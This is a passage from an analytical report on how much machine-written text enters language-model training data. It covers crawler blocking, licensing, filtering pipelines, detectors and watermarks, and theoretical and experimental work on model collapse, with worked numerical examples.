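| Human-written pages closed | Machine-written pages closed | Machine-written share of the rest |
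|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 5% | 0% | 21% |
| 25% | 3% | 24% |
| 60% | 9% | 36% |

The second row is close to the overall rates Lawenda measured. At that level, blocking adds less than one percentage point, far too little to explain the growth Visokay and colleagues found in Common Crawl since 2023. The third row is closer to the difference between large and ordinary sources. Lawenda reports that Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5 percent of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens and 3.4 percent of a random sample.

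The rates in the last row come from *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025), the closest thing to a direct test. It found that among news sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0 percent of reputable sites disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. The gap widened between September 2023 and May 2025, as reputable sites added rules and misinformation sites mostly left theirs unchanged. *AI Data Commons* (Zhu, 2026) also reports that higher-quality outlets withdraw from AI training at much higher rates.

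These studies sorted sites by reliability, which doesn't show whether a person or a language model wrote the text, since people write misinformation too. A proper test would compare AI-text detector results for sites that block AI crawlers and sites that don't, matched by subject and size. The 36 percent figure is also too high for most corpora, because a site counts as blocking even if it names only one company's crawler. Among the sites in Lawenda's study that named AI crawlers in robots.txt, only 18 to 53 percent, depending on the country, also blocked Common Crawl's. A newspaper that blocks only OpenAI can therefore still end up in Common Crawl's archive, which OpenAI's competitors download.

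### Who can pay for human writing

Developers can pay for access to some of the text they lose when websites block their crawlers. Reuters reported in 2024 that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. That year, the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title, half of a reported $5,000 fee, to let an AI company train on their books for three years. Licensing 100,000 books at $5,000 each would cost $500 million. Large AI companies can afford that, but a university group or a non-profit that trains open models usually cannot, and has to rely on free archives such as Common Crawl. The share of human-written text in training data may therefore come to differ between developers, depending also on how much weight each gives to licensed text.

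Publishers also differ in their ability to sell their work. Agarwal and Sen expect large publishers to negotiate licences, while small ones lack the bargaining power. According to Liu, Google reportedly pays about a hundred invited publishers when their work contributes to an AI answer, which excludes almost all publishers. These payments are for use in answers, and a publisher may still refuse to let Google train on the same articles.

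A publisher's bargaining power depends on a believable threat to withdraw its content. Until 2026, opting out of AI Overviews also meant losing search traffic. On 31 August, Google began letting all sites opt out of its AI answers without lowering their search rank. Liu followed 14,871 sites that already blocked AI crawlers and found that at least 99.5 percent had not opted out after a week. A wider sample showed no sign of sites opting out by mid-November. Owners who refuse to supply training data seem willing to have their content used in AI answers, presumably because a citation brings some visitors and a competitor would take their place if they opted out.

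Licences can also pay for writing without leading to more of it. A deal for an archive pays for work that already exists, and a forum's licence pays the company that hosts the posts, which does not have to share the money with the people who write them. As in the economic models of creator pay, the effect on new writing depends on whether the income reaches people who would otherwise stop writing.

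## Audits of what data filters keep

Developers discard most of the text that crawlers collect, so the machine-written share of a training corpus can differ widely from that of the web. The result depends on how often the filters keep each kind of page. Let s be the machine-written share before filtering, m the fraction of machine-written pages that the filters keep, and h the fraction of human-written pages that they keep. Then

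share after filtering = (s × m) ÷ (s × m + (1 − s) × h)

Visokay and colleagues estimated a machine-written share of 24 percent for August 2026, so 1,000 pages would include 240 machine-written pages and 760 human ones. A filter that keeps 10 percent of the human pages and 20 percent of the machine-written ones leaves 76 human pages and 48 machine-written ones, which raises the machine-written share to 39 percent. If the filter instead keeps only 5 percent of the machine-written pages, 12 of them remain and the share falls to 14 percent. Both filters discard about nine pages in ten, so the amount a developer removes doesn't show whether the share rose or fell.

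Many pipelines keep a fixed fraction of pages, such as the best-scoring 10 percent, so the machine-written pages they keep displace human-written ones. If the filter is twice as likely to keep a machine-written page, a human-written page's chance of selection falls from 10 percent to about 8 percent.

Nobody seems to have published m and h for a recent crawl and a current filter. Existing evidence covers single steps of the process or related kinds of text.

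### One pipeline, step by step

FineWeb, which the AI company Hugging Face released in 2024, holds 15 trillion tokens of English text from Common Crawl. In *GneissWeb*, Emami Gohari, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) filtered it again, leaving about 10 trillion tokens. Newer pipelines use similar steps. *FLUX* (2026) describes a first pass that removes text from benchmarks, followed by parsing, filtering, deduplication and quality classification.

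Common Crawl takes more pages from well-linked domains, where machine-written text is rarer, so selection begins before any filter runs. The 24 percent already includes that effect, since Visokay and colleagues sampled Common Crawl's archive. FineWeb then keeps only English pages, which raises the starting share of machine-written text. Visokay and colleagues found a share of 32.8 percent among English-only pages. Starting from that share, the two filters in the example would produce shares of 49 and 20 percent.

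Rule-based filters remove pages that don't look like prose. C4, an older corpus, excludes pages with fewer than three sentences and lines without closing punctuation, and FineWeb removes documents with many repeated lines or paragraphs. A language model writes complete, punctuated sentences by default, so a generated article passes easily, while a forum thread full of fragments may fail. These rules therefore probably raise the machine-written share. Public filters check format, not correctness. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that 93.6 percent of the code from a service that tries to disrupt AI training passed such filters, compared with 95.0 percent of real code, although about two-thirds of the service's samples contained errors. He and Govindan based their count of machine-dominated sites on pages that had also passed a quality filter for training corpora.

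Deduplication can raise the share of machine-written text, because older pages, which are more likely to be human-written, may appear in dozens of monthly crawls, while newer pages have appeared in only a few. Suppose a set of crawls contains 100 human-written pages ten times each and 100 machine-written pages twice each. Machine-written copies make up 17 percent of the total, but 50 percent once only one copy of each page is kept. FineWeb removes near-duplicates only within each crawl, so older pages can keep their extra copies. GneissWeb then keeps only the first occurrence of any repeated passage longer than 50 tokens, but it searches separate portions of each crawl independently.

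TxT360, another open corpus, removes near-duplicates across 99 crawls, which cuts the text by 80 percent. Its developers proposed a correction that repeats documents in proportion to the number of copies found. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) adopted this correction in *GAPERON*, where they trained French-English models on TxT360's web text. This weighting favours pages that stayed online for years or that other sites copied, and most of those pages probably predate ChatGPT.

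Godey and colleagues also give the amount of text left after each step for their French corpus:

| Step | Tokens left | Kept from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting corpus | 5.8 trillion | |
| Rule-based filters | 3.5 trillion | 60% |
| Near-duplicates removed within ten parts | 2.0 trillion | 57% |
| Near-duplicates removed across the whole corpus | 822 billion | 41% |
| Selection by quality scores | 715 billion | 87% |

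In this corpus, deduplication removed far more text than the quality classifier did. An audit that tested only the classifier would therefore miss the step that could most change the share of AI-written text.

GneissWeb's remaining filters score each document in several ways. One is a readability formula:

score = (number of words + number of words with up to three letters) ÷ number of sentences

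A kettle article with 600 words, 200 of them short, and 40 sentences scores 20. Lower scores mean the text is easier to read, so plain advice from a chatbot would score well. Another filter removes documents with an extreme number of tokens for their length. Two classifiers then estimate how closely each document resembles examples of good text.

The amount of text these filters discard limits how much they can change the machine-written share. GneissWeb keeps about two-thirds of FineWeb, so even if its filters removed only human text, they could raise the share from 24 percent to at most 36 percent. Corpora that rely on a single classifier, such as DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, discard around 90 percent of the text, so the share could change much more.

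Finally, developers decide how often the model sees each source. According to Emami Gohari and colleagues, large models typically train first on a very broad corpus and then on a smaller one of higher quality. A page with a high score can appear in both, so any preference in the scores affects training more than the number of kept pages suggests.

### Votes and links as filters

Popularity has influenced training corpora since before ChatGPT. OpenAI built WebText, the corpus for its 2019 model GPT-2, from pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three karma, Reddit's measure of net votes. According to *Examining User-Friendly and Open-Sourced Large GPT Models* (2023), OpenAI trained a classifier for GPT-3 on WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books, and prioritized Common Crawl pages that scored well. Reddit votes therefore influenced the selection of pages that no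 Reddit user had linked to.

Links from Wikipedia were used in a similar way. RedPajama, an open attempt to recreate the training data of Meta's Llama models, used a classifier to find pages resembling Wikipedia articles or the sources they cite. A Wikipedia citation is a stricter test than a Reddit vote, but both reflect what people chose to read and recommend.

DCLM, a corpus and benchmark from 2024, uses votes in a different way. Its classifier learned to tell two sets of "good" examples from random web pages. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the good examples as a mixture of two sources:

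- questions from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, with the answers that had the highest karma
- OpenHermes 2.5, a machine-generated set of instructions and responses

The Reddit answers come from a dataset published in 2019, so people wrote them, and today's votes can't change what the classifier learned. The classifier checks whether a new page uses words and phrases like those in the examples, regardless of the page's popularity. An article about kettles that no one has read can pass if its explanation sounds like a popular Reddit answer or a chatbot's reply.

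### Why a classifier might favour machine-written pages

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, explain what such a classifier measures. If it has learned perfectly from equal numbers of good examples and crawled pages, it gives a page the score

score = P(page in good examples) ÷ (P(page in good examples) + P(page in crawl))

where each P is how likely that page would be among texts of that kind. A high score therefore requires a page to resemble the good examples and also to be unusual for the crawl.

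The second condition matters as machine-written text spreads. Suppose a classifier is trained on good examples, half of which have a chatbot's style, and on crawled pages, only 1 percent of which do. If it used only style, it would give chatbot-style pages a score of 0.98 and others 0.34. If a developer retrained it on a crawl in which 24 percent of pages had that style, the scores would be 0.68 and 0.40. The preference shrinks because style is now less useful for distinguishing good examples from ordinary pages. A classifier trained on an old crawl keeps the stronger preference when applied to a new one.

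DCLM's crawled pages came from RefinedWeb, which was built mostly from crawls made before ChatGPT, so the first case is closer to the original classifier. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) points out that RefinedWeb also contains many well-formed documents. The classifier learned to treat those as low quality too, so it separates the groups partly by style and subject.

GneissWeb reuses DCLM's classifier and adds one of its own, which depends even more on machine-written examples. Of the new classifier's 200,000 training examples of high-quality text, 190,000 come from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks, blog posts, stories and how-to articles that the language model Mixtral generated. Mixtral also helped choose the other 10,000 by rating web pages for educational value. A generated how-to article would therefore closely resemble some of the classifier's training examples.

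Other developers train quality classifiers on a model's ratings, without any machine-written examples. Godey and colleagues had Llama 3.1 label 500,000 web documents as low, medium or high quality, then trained a smaller classifier to predict the labels. Such labels may reflect the labelling model's biases. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets* (2025), two Llama models rated human-written summaries 1.06 and 0.57 points lower on average than model-written ones, though this only suggests what might happen with web pages. Relevance labels may cause source bias in search in a similar way.

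Quality classifiers can also help remove bulk pages. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) uses one as its last stage to remove text that is well formed but generic or promotional, as much content-farm writing is. Whether the classifier succeeds depends on its training examples. One of the four classifiers compared in the paper was trained on OpenHermes and the Reddit explanations, as DCLM's was.

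### What tests of the filters found

Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, ran human-written and machine-written text through the same filters. They collected YouTube comments from 2018 and 2019 and had language models write comments on the same videos. Single comments are too short for a training corpus, so they combined the comments into longer documents. The filters then removed documents that were hard to read, had unusual tokens, were unusually easy or hard for GPT-2 to predict, or were nearly identical in meaning to another document.

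Human comments survived most often, along with comments from several models that were each given a different aspect of the video to discuss. Comments from a single model without such guidance survived less often. Tripto and colleagues attribute the difference to diversity, which fits the last filter, since one model tends to repeat the same few points. Filters that compare meaning could therefore remove some of the near-identical articles from a content farm, even if each uses different words.

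The results for quality scores were less clear. An educational-value classifier gave human and machine-written comments similarly low scores. A general quality classifier put most ordinary machine-written text in its middle category, while human text was spread more widely. A filter that removes only the lowest category would therefore favour machine-written text, but one that keeps only the highest could favour human text.

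These results don't transfer directly to web articles, because comments are informal and the filters did not include DCLM's classifier. Tripto and colleagues also assembled the documents differently, aiming for about 200 words in most cases but only 40 for comments written with an assigned aspect. Length may therefore explain part of the difference in survival.

Carefully made synthetic text can score much higher. *It's All Training* (2026) introduces SYNTH, a corpus of questions, answers and reasoning that models generated from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. An automatic quality annotator rated it above several open web corpora, with the largest leads in educational value and signs of reasoning. The added reasoning explains part of the lead in signs of reasoning, but not the lead in educational value. This is good evidence that quality scores don't penalise text simply because a machine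 wrote it. It is weaker evidence about a page that a content farm produced for one cent, because SYNTH's developers chose the source articles and controlled what the models wrote.

To test how strongly classifiers prefer a particular format, Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions from three well-known benchmarks, each with its solution, among 99,965 FineWeb documents and had four classifiers rank all 100,000. DCLM's classifier placed every question from two of the benchmarks, MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics), in the top 5 percent. Keeping only that 5 percent would make such questions about 20 times as common in the corpus. FineWeb-Edu's classifier also ranked them highly. The researchers' own classifier, which learned from broader judgements of quality, did not noticeably favour them.

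This experiment was about leaked test questions, most of which people wrote. It shows a preference for a short question followed by a direct answer and a brief explanation. Chatbots and people who run advice sites both readily write in that format. The factor of 20 can't apply to machine-written pages in general, because a group that starts at 24 percent can become at most about four times as common.

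Even for leaked questions, the effect in finished corpora may be smaller. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) counted documents that share a run of ten words or tokens with a benchmark. It found 841 per billion tokens in a high-quality portion of FineWeb-Edu and 814 in a low-quality portion, a difference of 3 percent. The counts also include documents that match a benchmark only on common phrases, which could hide a larger difference in leaked questions.

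### FineWeb's check of newer crawls

In 2024, Penedo and colleagues looked for machine-written text in FineWeb, the dataset they had built. In the text from each crawl, they counted words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, such as "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The text had already been through FineWeb's filters, so the increase indicates that they let machine-written pages through.

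Penedo and colleagues also trained separate small models on samples from each crawl. Models trained on the newest crawls did at least as well on benchmarks as those trained on older ones. They concluded that machine-written text did not seem to do drastic harm at that scale, and might even help, but left open whether the same would hold for much larger models.

The comparison has three weaknesses. Common Crawl changes which sites it visits and how many pages it takes, so crawls differ in more than their machine-written share. Training on text that explains things in a question-and-answer style raises benchmark scores, so a corpus could improve a model's scores while losing variety that no benchmark measures. The newest crawls then available dated from early 2024, when far less of the web was machine-written.

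Researchers could audit an open corpus directly by running the same detector on 10,000 random pages from a recent crawl and another 10,000 from the pages that survive filtering. This would cost only about $1,500 at the rate He and Govindan quote for Pangram's commercial detector. Comparing the two samples would partly cancel the detector's errors, as long as the detector made them equally often before and after filtering.

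### Using only text from before 2022

The surest way to avoid machine-written text is to use pages that a crawler captured before such text became common. Capture dates are more reliable than dates printed on pages, which can be wrong, and a page captured in 2021 can't contain text from ChatGPT. Large collections of these early captures already exist. According to *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), the pool of crawled pages behind DCLM, all from before 2023, probably contains only a small amount of AI-generated text.

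A strict date limit also excludes everything people have written since. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), models did worse on text from a different period than their training data, and further training on the task did not fully make up for it. A model trained only on old pages could answer questions about descaling a kettle but not about a law passed last year. Developers can compromise by using the oldest available copy of each page and adding recent text only from chosen sources. This works well for pages that have hardly changed, but it leaves out new human-written sites unless developers choose them.

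### Labels and watermarks

Labels on AI-written text would let a developer keep recent human text and remove or limit the rest. But publishers can hide their use of AI, so a missing label is only weak evidence that a person wrote the text.

A watermark doesn't depend on the publisher. In a common design, the language model uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into two halves before each token, and slightly favours one half. Anyone with the key can count how many tokens come from the favoured half. In ordinary text of 400 tokens, about 200 would. If 240 do, the excess is four standard deviations, which would happen by chance in about one human text in 30,000.

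At that error rate, a developer would lose very little human writing. But the method finds only text from models whose makers add a watermark and share the key or a detection service. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can switch the watermark off, and heavy rewriting of the text weakens it. A company can recognise output from its own watermarked models, but its next corpus will also contain text from its competitors' models.

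### Removing pages with a detector

In the retention formula, a detector keeps a fraction of machine-written pages equal to 1 minus its sensitivity and a fraction of human pages equal to its specificity. If 24 percent of pages are machine-written, a detector that catches 80 percent of them and wrongly flags 5 percent of human pages reduces the share to 6 percent. If newer models lower its sensitivity to 40 percent, the share falls only to 17 percent, and the developer still loses 5 percent of the human pages. Good detectors take a lot of compute to run on billions of pages, so it makes sense to apply them last, to the pages kept by filters that need less compute.

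Myakala, Namburi and colleagues (2026), in *SynthSentry*, propose scoring whole portions of a corpus instead of single documents, so that errors on individual texts average out. Their system compares three properties with those of a reference sample from before generative AI:

- how varied the vocabulary is
- how quickly the frequency of word sequences drops off from common to rare ones
- how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is

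The score is the distance from the reference sample, adjusted for how much each property normally varies and how much the properties overlap. Legal, clinical and programming text is naturally repetitive, so a simple threshold raised four times as many false alarms as intended. Recalibrating the threshold for each subject brought the rate close to the target.

In a small training test, Myakala and colleagues found no loss of accuracy from machine-written text, so they could not show that removing it helps. They did find a risk in removing more text than was machine-written. A developer who overestimates the machine-written share may do more harm by discarding human text than by leaving some machine-written text in.

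### Weighting sources

Developers can also change the share of machine-written text without judging individual pages, by sampling some sources more often than others. If half of the tokens come from web text that is 39 percent machine-written, and the rest come from older books and licensed human writing, the overall share is just under 20 percent.

In Visokay and colleagues' sample of web pages from 2019 to 2026, the most central domains hold 4.2 percent of the usable pages but 30.2 percent of all PageRank. Judging by the published figures for each tier of domains, weighting the tiers by PageRank instead of page count would lower the machine-written share for August 2026 from 24 percent to between 16 and 21 percent.

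Weighting by link popularity reduces the machine-written share only modestly, and it removes text from small sites. These sites have the highest machine-written share, but some are written by hobbyists, such as one who has tried several ways to descale an old kettle. In the economic models, people are most likely to keep writing in such niches, so the weighting would remove some of the human text that is hardest to replace. Choosing sources by type, such as government records or forums with active moderators, could avoid part of that loss but requires far more manual work.

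### Accepting good machine-written text

Some developers may not want to remove machine-written text. A correct, clear explanation can be useful to a model whether a person or a machine wrote it, and developers already generate synthetic data on purpose. SYNTH's high quality scores support this position. But the filters described above mostly judge style and format, so developers who rely on them also accept text that looks good but is wrong. Unlike deliberate synthetic data, a page from the open web comes without a known generator or any check.

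Filtering might also matter less in the future. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* projects that, with enough computing power, models trained on raw Common Crawl would outperform those trained on filtered versions. Reaching that point could take up to about 10^30 arithmetic operations for the filters tested, thousands of times more than today's models use. A developer who stopped filtering would train on the raw crawl, which is now about 24 percent machine-written. The projection uses data from before 2023, so it doesn't show whether raw text stays as useful when models write much more of it.

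### What closed laboratories disclose

Companies often disclose the size of a training corpus and say in general terms that they filter it. Meta reported that Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens. But Emami Gohari and colleagues note that the training data of leading models such as Llama 3 is not public, and that there is little information on how the companies made it. *AboutMe* (2024), an audit of ten common filters, likewise found that some descriptions of the process were too vague to reproduce it and others were missing. According to *It's All Training*, many leading laboratories also have their own synthetic datasets, none of which are public.

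To estimate the machine-written share of a closed corpus, outsiders would need the dates of the crawls, the classifier's examples and threshold, the weight of each source, and the results of any detector. Laboratories rarely publish any of these in full. The open pipelines show which filters are possible, but a company with licensed text, its own crawler and a private detector could get a very different mix from the same web.

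## Theory and experiments on model collapse

The best-known worry about training on machine-written text is model collapse, a loss of quality or variety over successive generations of models that learn from the output of earlier ones. Theorists have proved both that collapse must happen and that it need not. These results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about what happens to the old data and often define collapse differently.

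### Three meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 research papers and found eight definitions, which fall into three groups:

- Rising error means that each new model predicts human text worse than the last. Some researchers count any increase as collapse, others only a sudden one or one that continues without limit.
- Vanishing rare cases means that models lose unusual words, facts or styles, while common ones survive. In the extreme case, a model produces the same thing every time.
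- Slower gains from scale means that more data still helps, but less than the same amount of human text would. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A Tale of Tails*, describe collapse in this way.

Researchers usually measure error as test loss. They show the model human text it has not seen, note the probability p it gave to each token that came next, and average −ln(p) over all tokens. This average can hide that a model has become worse at rare cases. Suppose rare topics supply 1 percent of the tokens, and the loss starts at 3.00 on all topics. If it rises to 4.00 on the rare topics and falls to 2.98 on the rest, the average falls to 2.99, so the model looks slightly better although it has become much worse on the rare topics.

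### Training only on the previous model's output

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) made the term "model collapse" famous with an experiment in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, and trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which they used to train the next model. They repeated this for several generations.

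Later models were worse at predicting the original articles. Schaeffer and colleagues interpret an earlier version of the experiment as showing that perplexity first rose, then fell back to between 12.5 and 50 percent above the first model's level. More of the generated text consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned a very high probability, and a small part consisted of sequences it would never have generated. When Shumailov and colleagues mixed in a random 10 percent of the original data at every generation, performance fell only slightly, but those models also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five.

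The models generated text with beam search, which probably made the narrowing worse. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so it avoids unusual wording even when the model has learned it.

Rare material can also disappear by chance. If a fraction q of all texts covers a topic and the next model learns from M texts, the chance that none of them covers it is

(1 − q)^M

Suppose one article in 10,000 covers a particular old kettle, and each model learns from 10,000 articles written by the previous model. In one generation, there is a 37 percent chance that none of the articles cover the kettle, and then no later model can learn about it. With 100,000 articles, the chance is about 0.005 percent.

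Total collapse, in which only one kind of text remains, takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues show that in this simple model, the expected number of generations before it happens grows in proportion to the amount of data. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse. This is reassuring for the language as a whole, but much less so for information about the old kettle, because its survival depends on how many articles cover the kettle.

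### A worked example with a bell curve

A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, makes it possible to follow the loss of variety from one generation to the next. Let each text be a single number, and let human texts have a variance of 1, where variance is the average squared distance from the mean. Each new model sees n = 100 numbers drawn from the previous one. It fits a bell curve by maximum likelihood, which here means adopting the mean and variance of its sample. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so the fitted variance is on average a little too small:

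expected new variance = (n − 1)/n × old variance = 0.99 × old variance

After 100 generations without new human data, the expected variance falls to 0.99^100 of its original value, or about 37 percent. A typical run keeps only about 13 percent, but a few runs keep much more and raise the average. The distribution's mean also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Shumailov and colleagues prove a similar theorem using an estimate without the downward bias. The expected variance stays at 1, but in almost every run the variance eventually shrinks towards zero. The expected distance from the original distribution also grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that this distance grows because the mean drifts, not because rare cases are lost, so one theorem can involve two kinds of collapse.

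Now suppose that a fraction a of each generation's data is fresh human text. Ignoring the drift of the mean, the variance changes by

new variance = 0.99 × (a + (1 − a) × old variance)

and settles at

0.99a ÷ (1 − 0.99(1 − a))

The table also gives the result for n = 10, where 0.9 replaces 0.99.

| Fresh human share | Long-run variance, n = 100 | Long-run variance, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
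| 1% | 50% | 8% |
| 10% | 91% | 47% |
| 76% | 99% | 87% |

A human share of 76 percent matches Visokay and colleagues' estimate that 24 percent of web pages contain machine-written text. At that share, almost all the variety survives, and even a 10 percent human share preserves most of it when n is 100. The last column is closer to a niche with ten articles, where the same human share preserves much less variety. Including the drift would raise the figures somewhat, for example from 91 to about 95 percent, because combining human and machine texts with different means widens the overall spread.

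The example omits most of what makes text complicated. Language has many dimensions, and a model that has never seen a particular kettle can still reason about it from other kettles. In the example, all the machine text comes from one model, nobody edits or selects it, and the old human data disappears after each round. Most importantly, each model in the example matches its data except for sampling error. But a chatbot that writes web pages has been through post-training and follows a prompt, so its text differs from human text in consistent ways that a larger sample would not remove.

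### Keeping the old data

Human-written pages remain on the web after a developer releases a model. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) therefore tested whether it matters if generated text replaces earlier training data or is added to it. They trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size. To replace the data, they trained the next model only on the new stories; to accumulate it, they trained the next model on the original stories and everything generated since.

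Test loss rose from generation to generation when new synthetic data replaced the earlier data, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. Because accumulation also gave the models more data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a third condition with equally large but fully synthetic datasets. Loss still rose, although more slowly than with replacement, so dataset size could not explain the whole benefit of accumulation.

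They also proved a result for linear regression, a method that predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. If E is the error of the first model, the error after k generations is

- with replacement: E × k
- with accumulation: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

After 100 generations, the squared error is 100 times the original if each generation's data replaces the previous data, and 1.63 times the original if the data accumulates. With accumulation, the data added in generation k makes up only 1/k of the pool, so its noise adds 1/k² times the original squared error. The sum of these contributions never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times the original.

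The proof assumes that the original data is kept permanently, that each generation adds the same amount of synthetic data, and that no new human data is added. By the hundredth generation, only 1 percent of the pool is human, yet the error is still bounded. However, the growing pool no longer improves the model. The error rises by 63 percent, whereas one hundred times as much human data would have cut it by about 99 percent. Accumulation therefore avoids unlimited collapse under the first definition but is still a severe case under the third.

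A stable loss is also weak evidence that variety survives. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset in a deliberately narrow vocabulary, so it had few rare cases to lose. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues experimented with images of faces, accumulating data preserved major differences such as gender, but the generated faces lost details such as glasses and accessories, and the test error rose slowly. They also mention a study in which a different image model deteriorated quickly even though its data accumulated.

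Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from the same graph because they define model collapse differently. In a 2023 experiment by Alemohammad and colleagues, the error of an image model doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who defined collapse as error that grows without limit, cited the plateau as evidence that accumulating data prevents it.

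Ott's thesis, *Context Collapse* (2025), strengthens the earlier theory. It studies regression and bell curves under both replacement and accumulation, and proves that collapse occurs almost surely, instead of only on average, unless the data grows fast enough or earlier data stays in use. Less is known about a third arrangement, in which all the data accumulates but each model trains on a sample of it. Schaeffer and colleagues report that test loss seems to stabilise in this case, but nobody had proved that it must.

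### A small share of flawed text

Accumulation keeps sampling noise under control, but it can't correct an error that every machine-written text shares. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study this problem in a single round of training, without any generations. A fraction p of the training examples comes from a source whose answers are systematically wrong. For a simple regression with plenty of data, the error is approximately

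error = σ² × d/n + p² × c²

Here σ² is the random noise in the answers, d is the number of quantities the model has to learn, n is the number of examples, and c² is the average squared gap between the flawed answers and the right ones. More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Unless p or c falls towards zero, the error levels off above what human data alone would achieve.

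This is the source of the claim that even 1 percent of synthetic data can cause collapse, but the size of the effect depends on the synthetic share. If σ² and c² are both 1, a 1 percent share creates an error floor of 0.0001, which equals the ordinary error only when the model has 10,000 examples for each quantity it has to learn. With a 24 percent share, the floor is 0.0576, which equals the ordinary error at about 17 examples per quantity.

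Dohmatob and colleagues hold both the share and the quality gap fixed as the data grows. They define synthetic data as any training data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, so forum posts written by people would count as synthetic for a model tested on encyclopedia articles. The theorem is therefore about mixing in misleading data of any origin. It applies to web text only to the extent that machine-written pages are consistently wrong or unrepresentative, and c² should shrink if models improve.

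To test the theory on language, the researchers had GPT-2-small, a 124-million-parameter model, write stories and mixed these with the original stories. Moderate amounts of generated text slowed the improvement from additional data. They expected improvement to eventually plateau or become much slower, but did not report a plateau with these mixtures. Among models trained only on generated stories, deeper models did better than shallower ones below 10 billion tokens and worse above 30 billion.

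Giving the flawed data less weight doesn't fully solve the problem. In the theory, the best weight for the flawed data approaches zero when human data is plentiful, but a developer can apply that weight only if it knows which texts are flawed.

### New human writing and several models

In the Gaussian example, fresh human text stopped the variance from falling to zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, derive a more general result for a model that learns how often each possible next token follows a given context. They assume that each generation trains on n examples, of which a share a comes from people and the rest from the latest model. The model does not know which are which. The expected squared error settles at

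first model's error ÷ (1 − (n − 1)/n × (1 − a)²)

When n is large, the error is about 6 percent higher than the first model's if people write 76 percent of the data, and about five times the first model's if they write 10 percent. If they write none, it is n times the first model's.

If the dataset also grows without limit from one generation to the next, and the human share stays above some minimum, the error falls to zero. The error can fall to zero even if the human share declines towards zero, as long as the share declines slowly and the datasets grow fast enough. For example, this happens when the human share in generation t is 1/t and the number of examples grows as t².

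These optimistic results assume that each model reproduces its training data without bias, so its output contains real information mixed with noise. Removing that output can then do more harm than good. In the previous section's example, a detector lowered the machine-written share from 24 to 6 percent. By Bakshi and Chakraborty's formulas, that detector would also discard 23 percent of the data and raise the final error by about 23 percent. If the machine text has a systematic error, as in Strong Model Collapse, the detector removes much of that error and may be worth the lost data. Which theory applies depends on whether a chatbot's mistakes cancel out over many pages or point in the same direction.

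Machine-written pages on the web come from many models. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent the models as points in a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from its output. A stable source is one that does not change, such as human data or an old model that nobody retrains. A model avoids collapse if every model it learns from, directly or indirectly, can be traced back to a stable source.

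A model can collapse even if it trains on some human text. If model B trains only on its own output, and model A trains on human text and B's output, B's errors grow without limit and A absorbs part of them, so both collapse. Developers who train on the open web probably meet the theorem's condition, since nearly all of them use pages from before ChatGPT. But the theorem assumes that every model is trained to learn the same distribution, and it defines collapse in terms of error. A model can meet the condition and still lose minor styles or topics.

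Having several models helps only where their mistakes differ. In the regression formula, if k equally common models have independent errors plus an error they all share, then

c² = shared part + individual part ÷ k

If the shared and model-specific parts are 0.5 each, going from one model to ten reduces c² from 1 to 0.55. Adding more models can't bring it below 0.5. Chatbots that all explain a subject in the same order and tone would have a large shared part.

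### Tests with deliberate synthetic data

The largest experiments use synthetic text generated deliberately for training. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. They compared web text from Common Crawl with two kinds of synthetic text. The first was web pages that a model had rephrased as clear encyclopedic prose or as questions and answers. The second was textbook chapters that the model wrote from outlines based on words sampled from web pages.

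| Synthetic share of the training data | Rephrased web pages | Generated textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | No clear improvement over web text | Clearly worse than web text |
| 67% | Better than web text, similar to the 33% mixture | Worse than web text |
| 33% | Better than web text, reaching the same loss 5 to 10 times faster at large data budgets | Better than web text after about 20 billion tokens |

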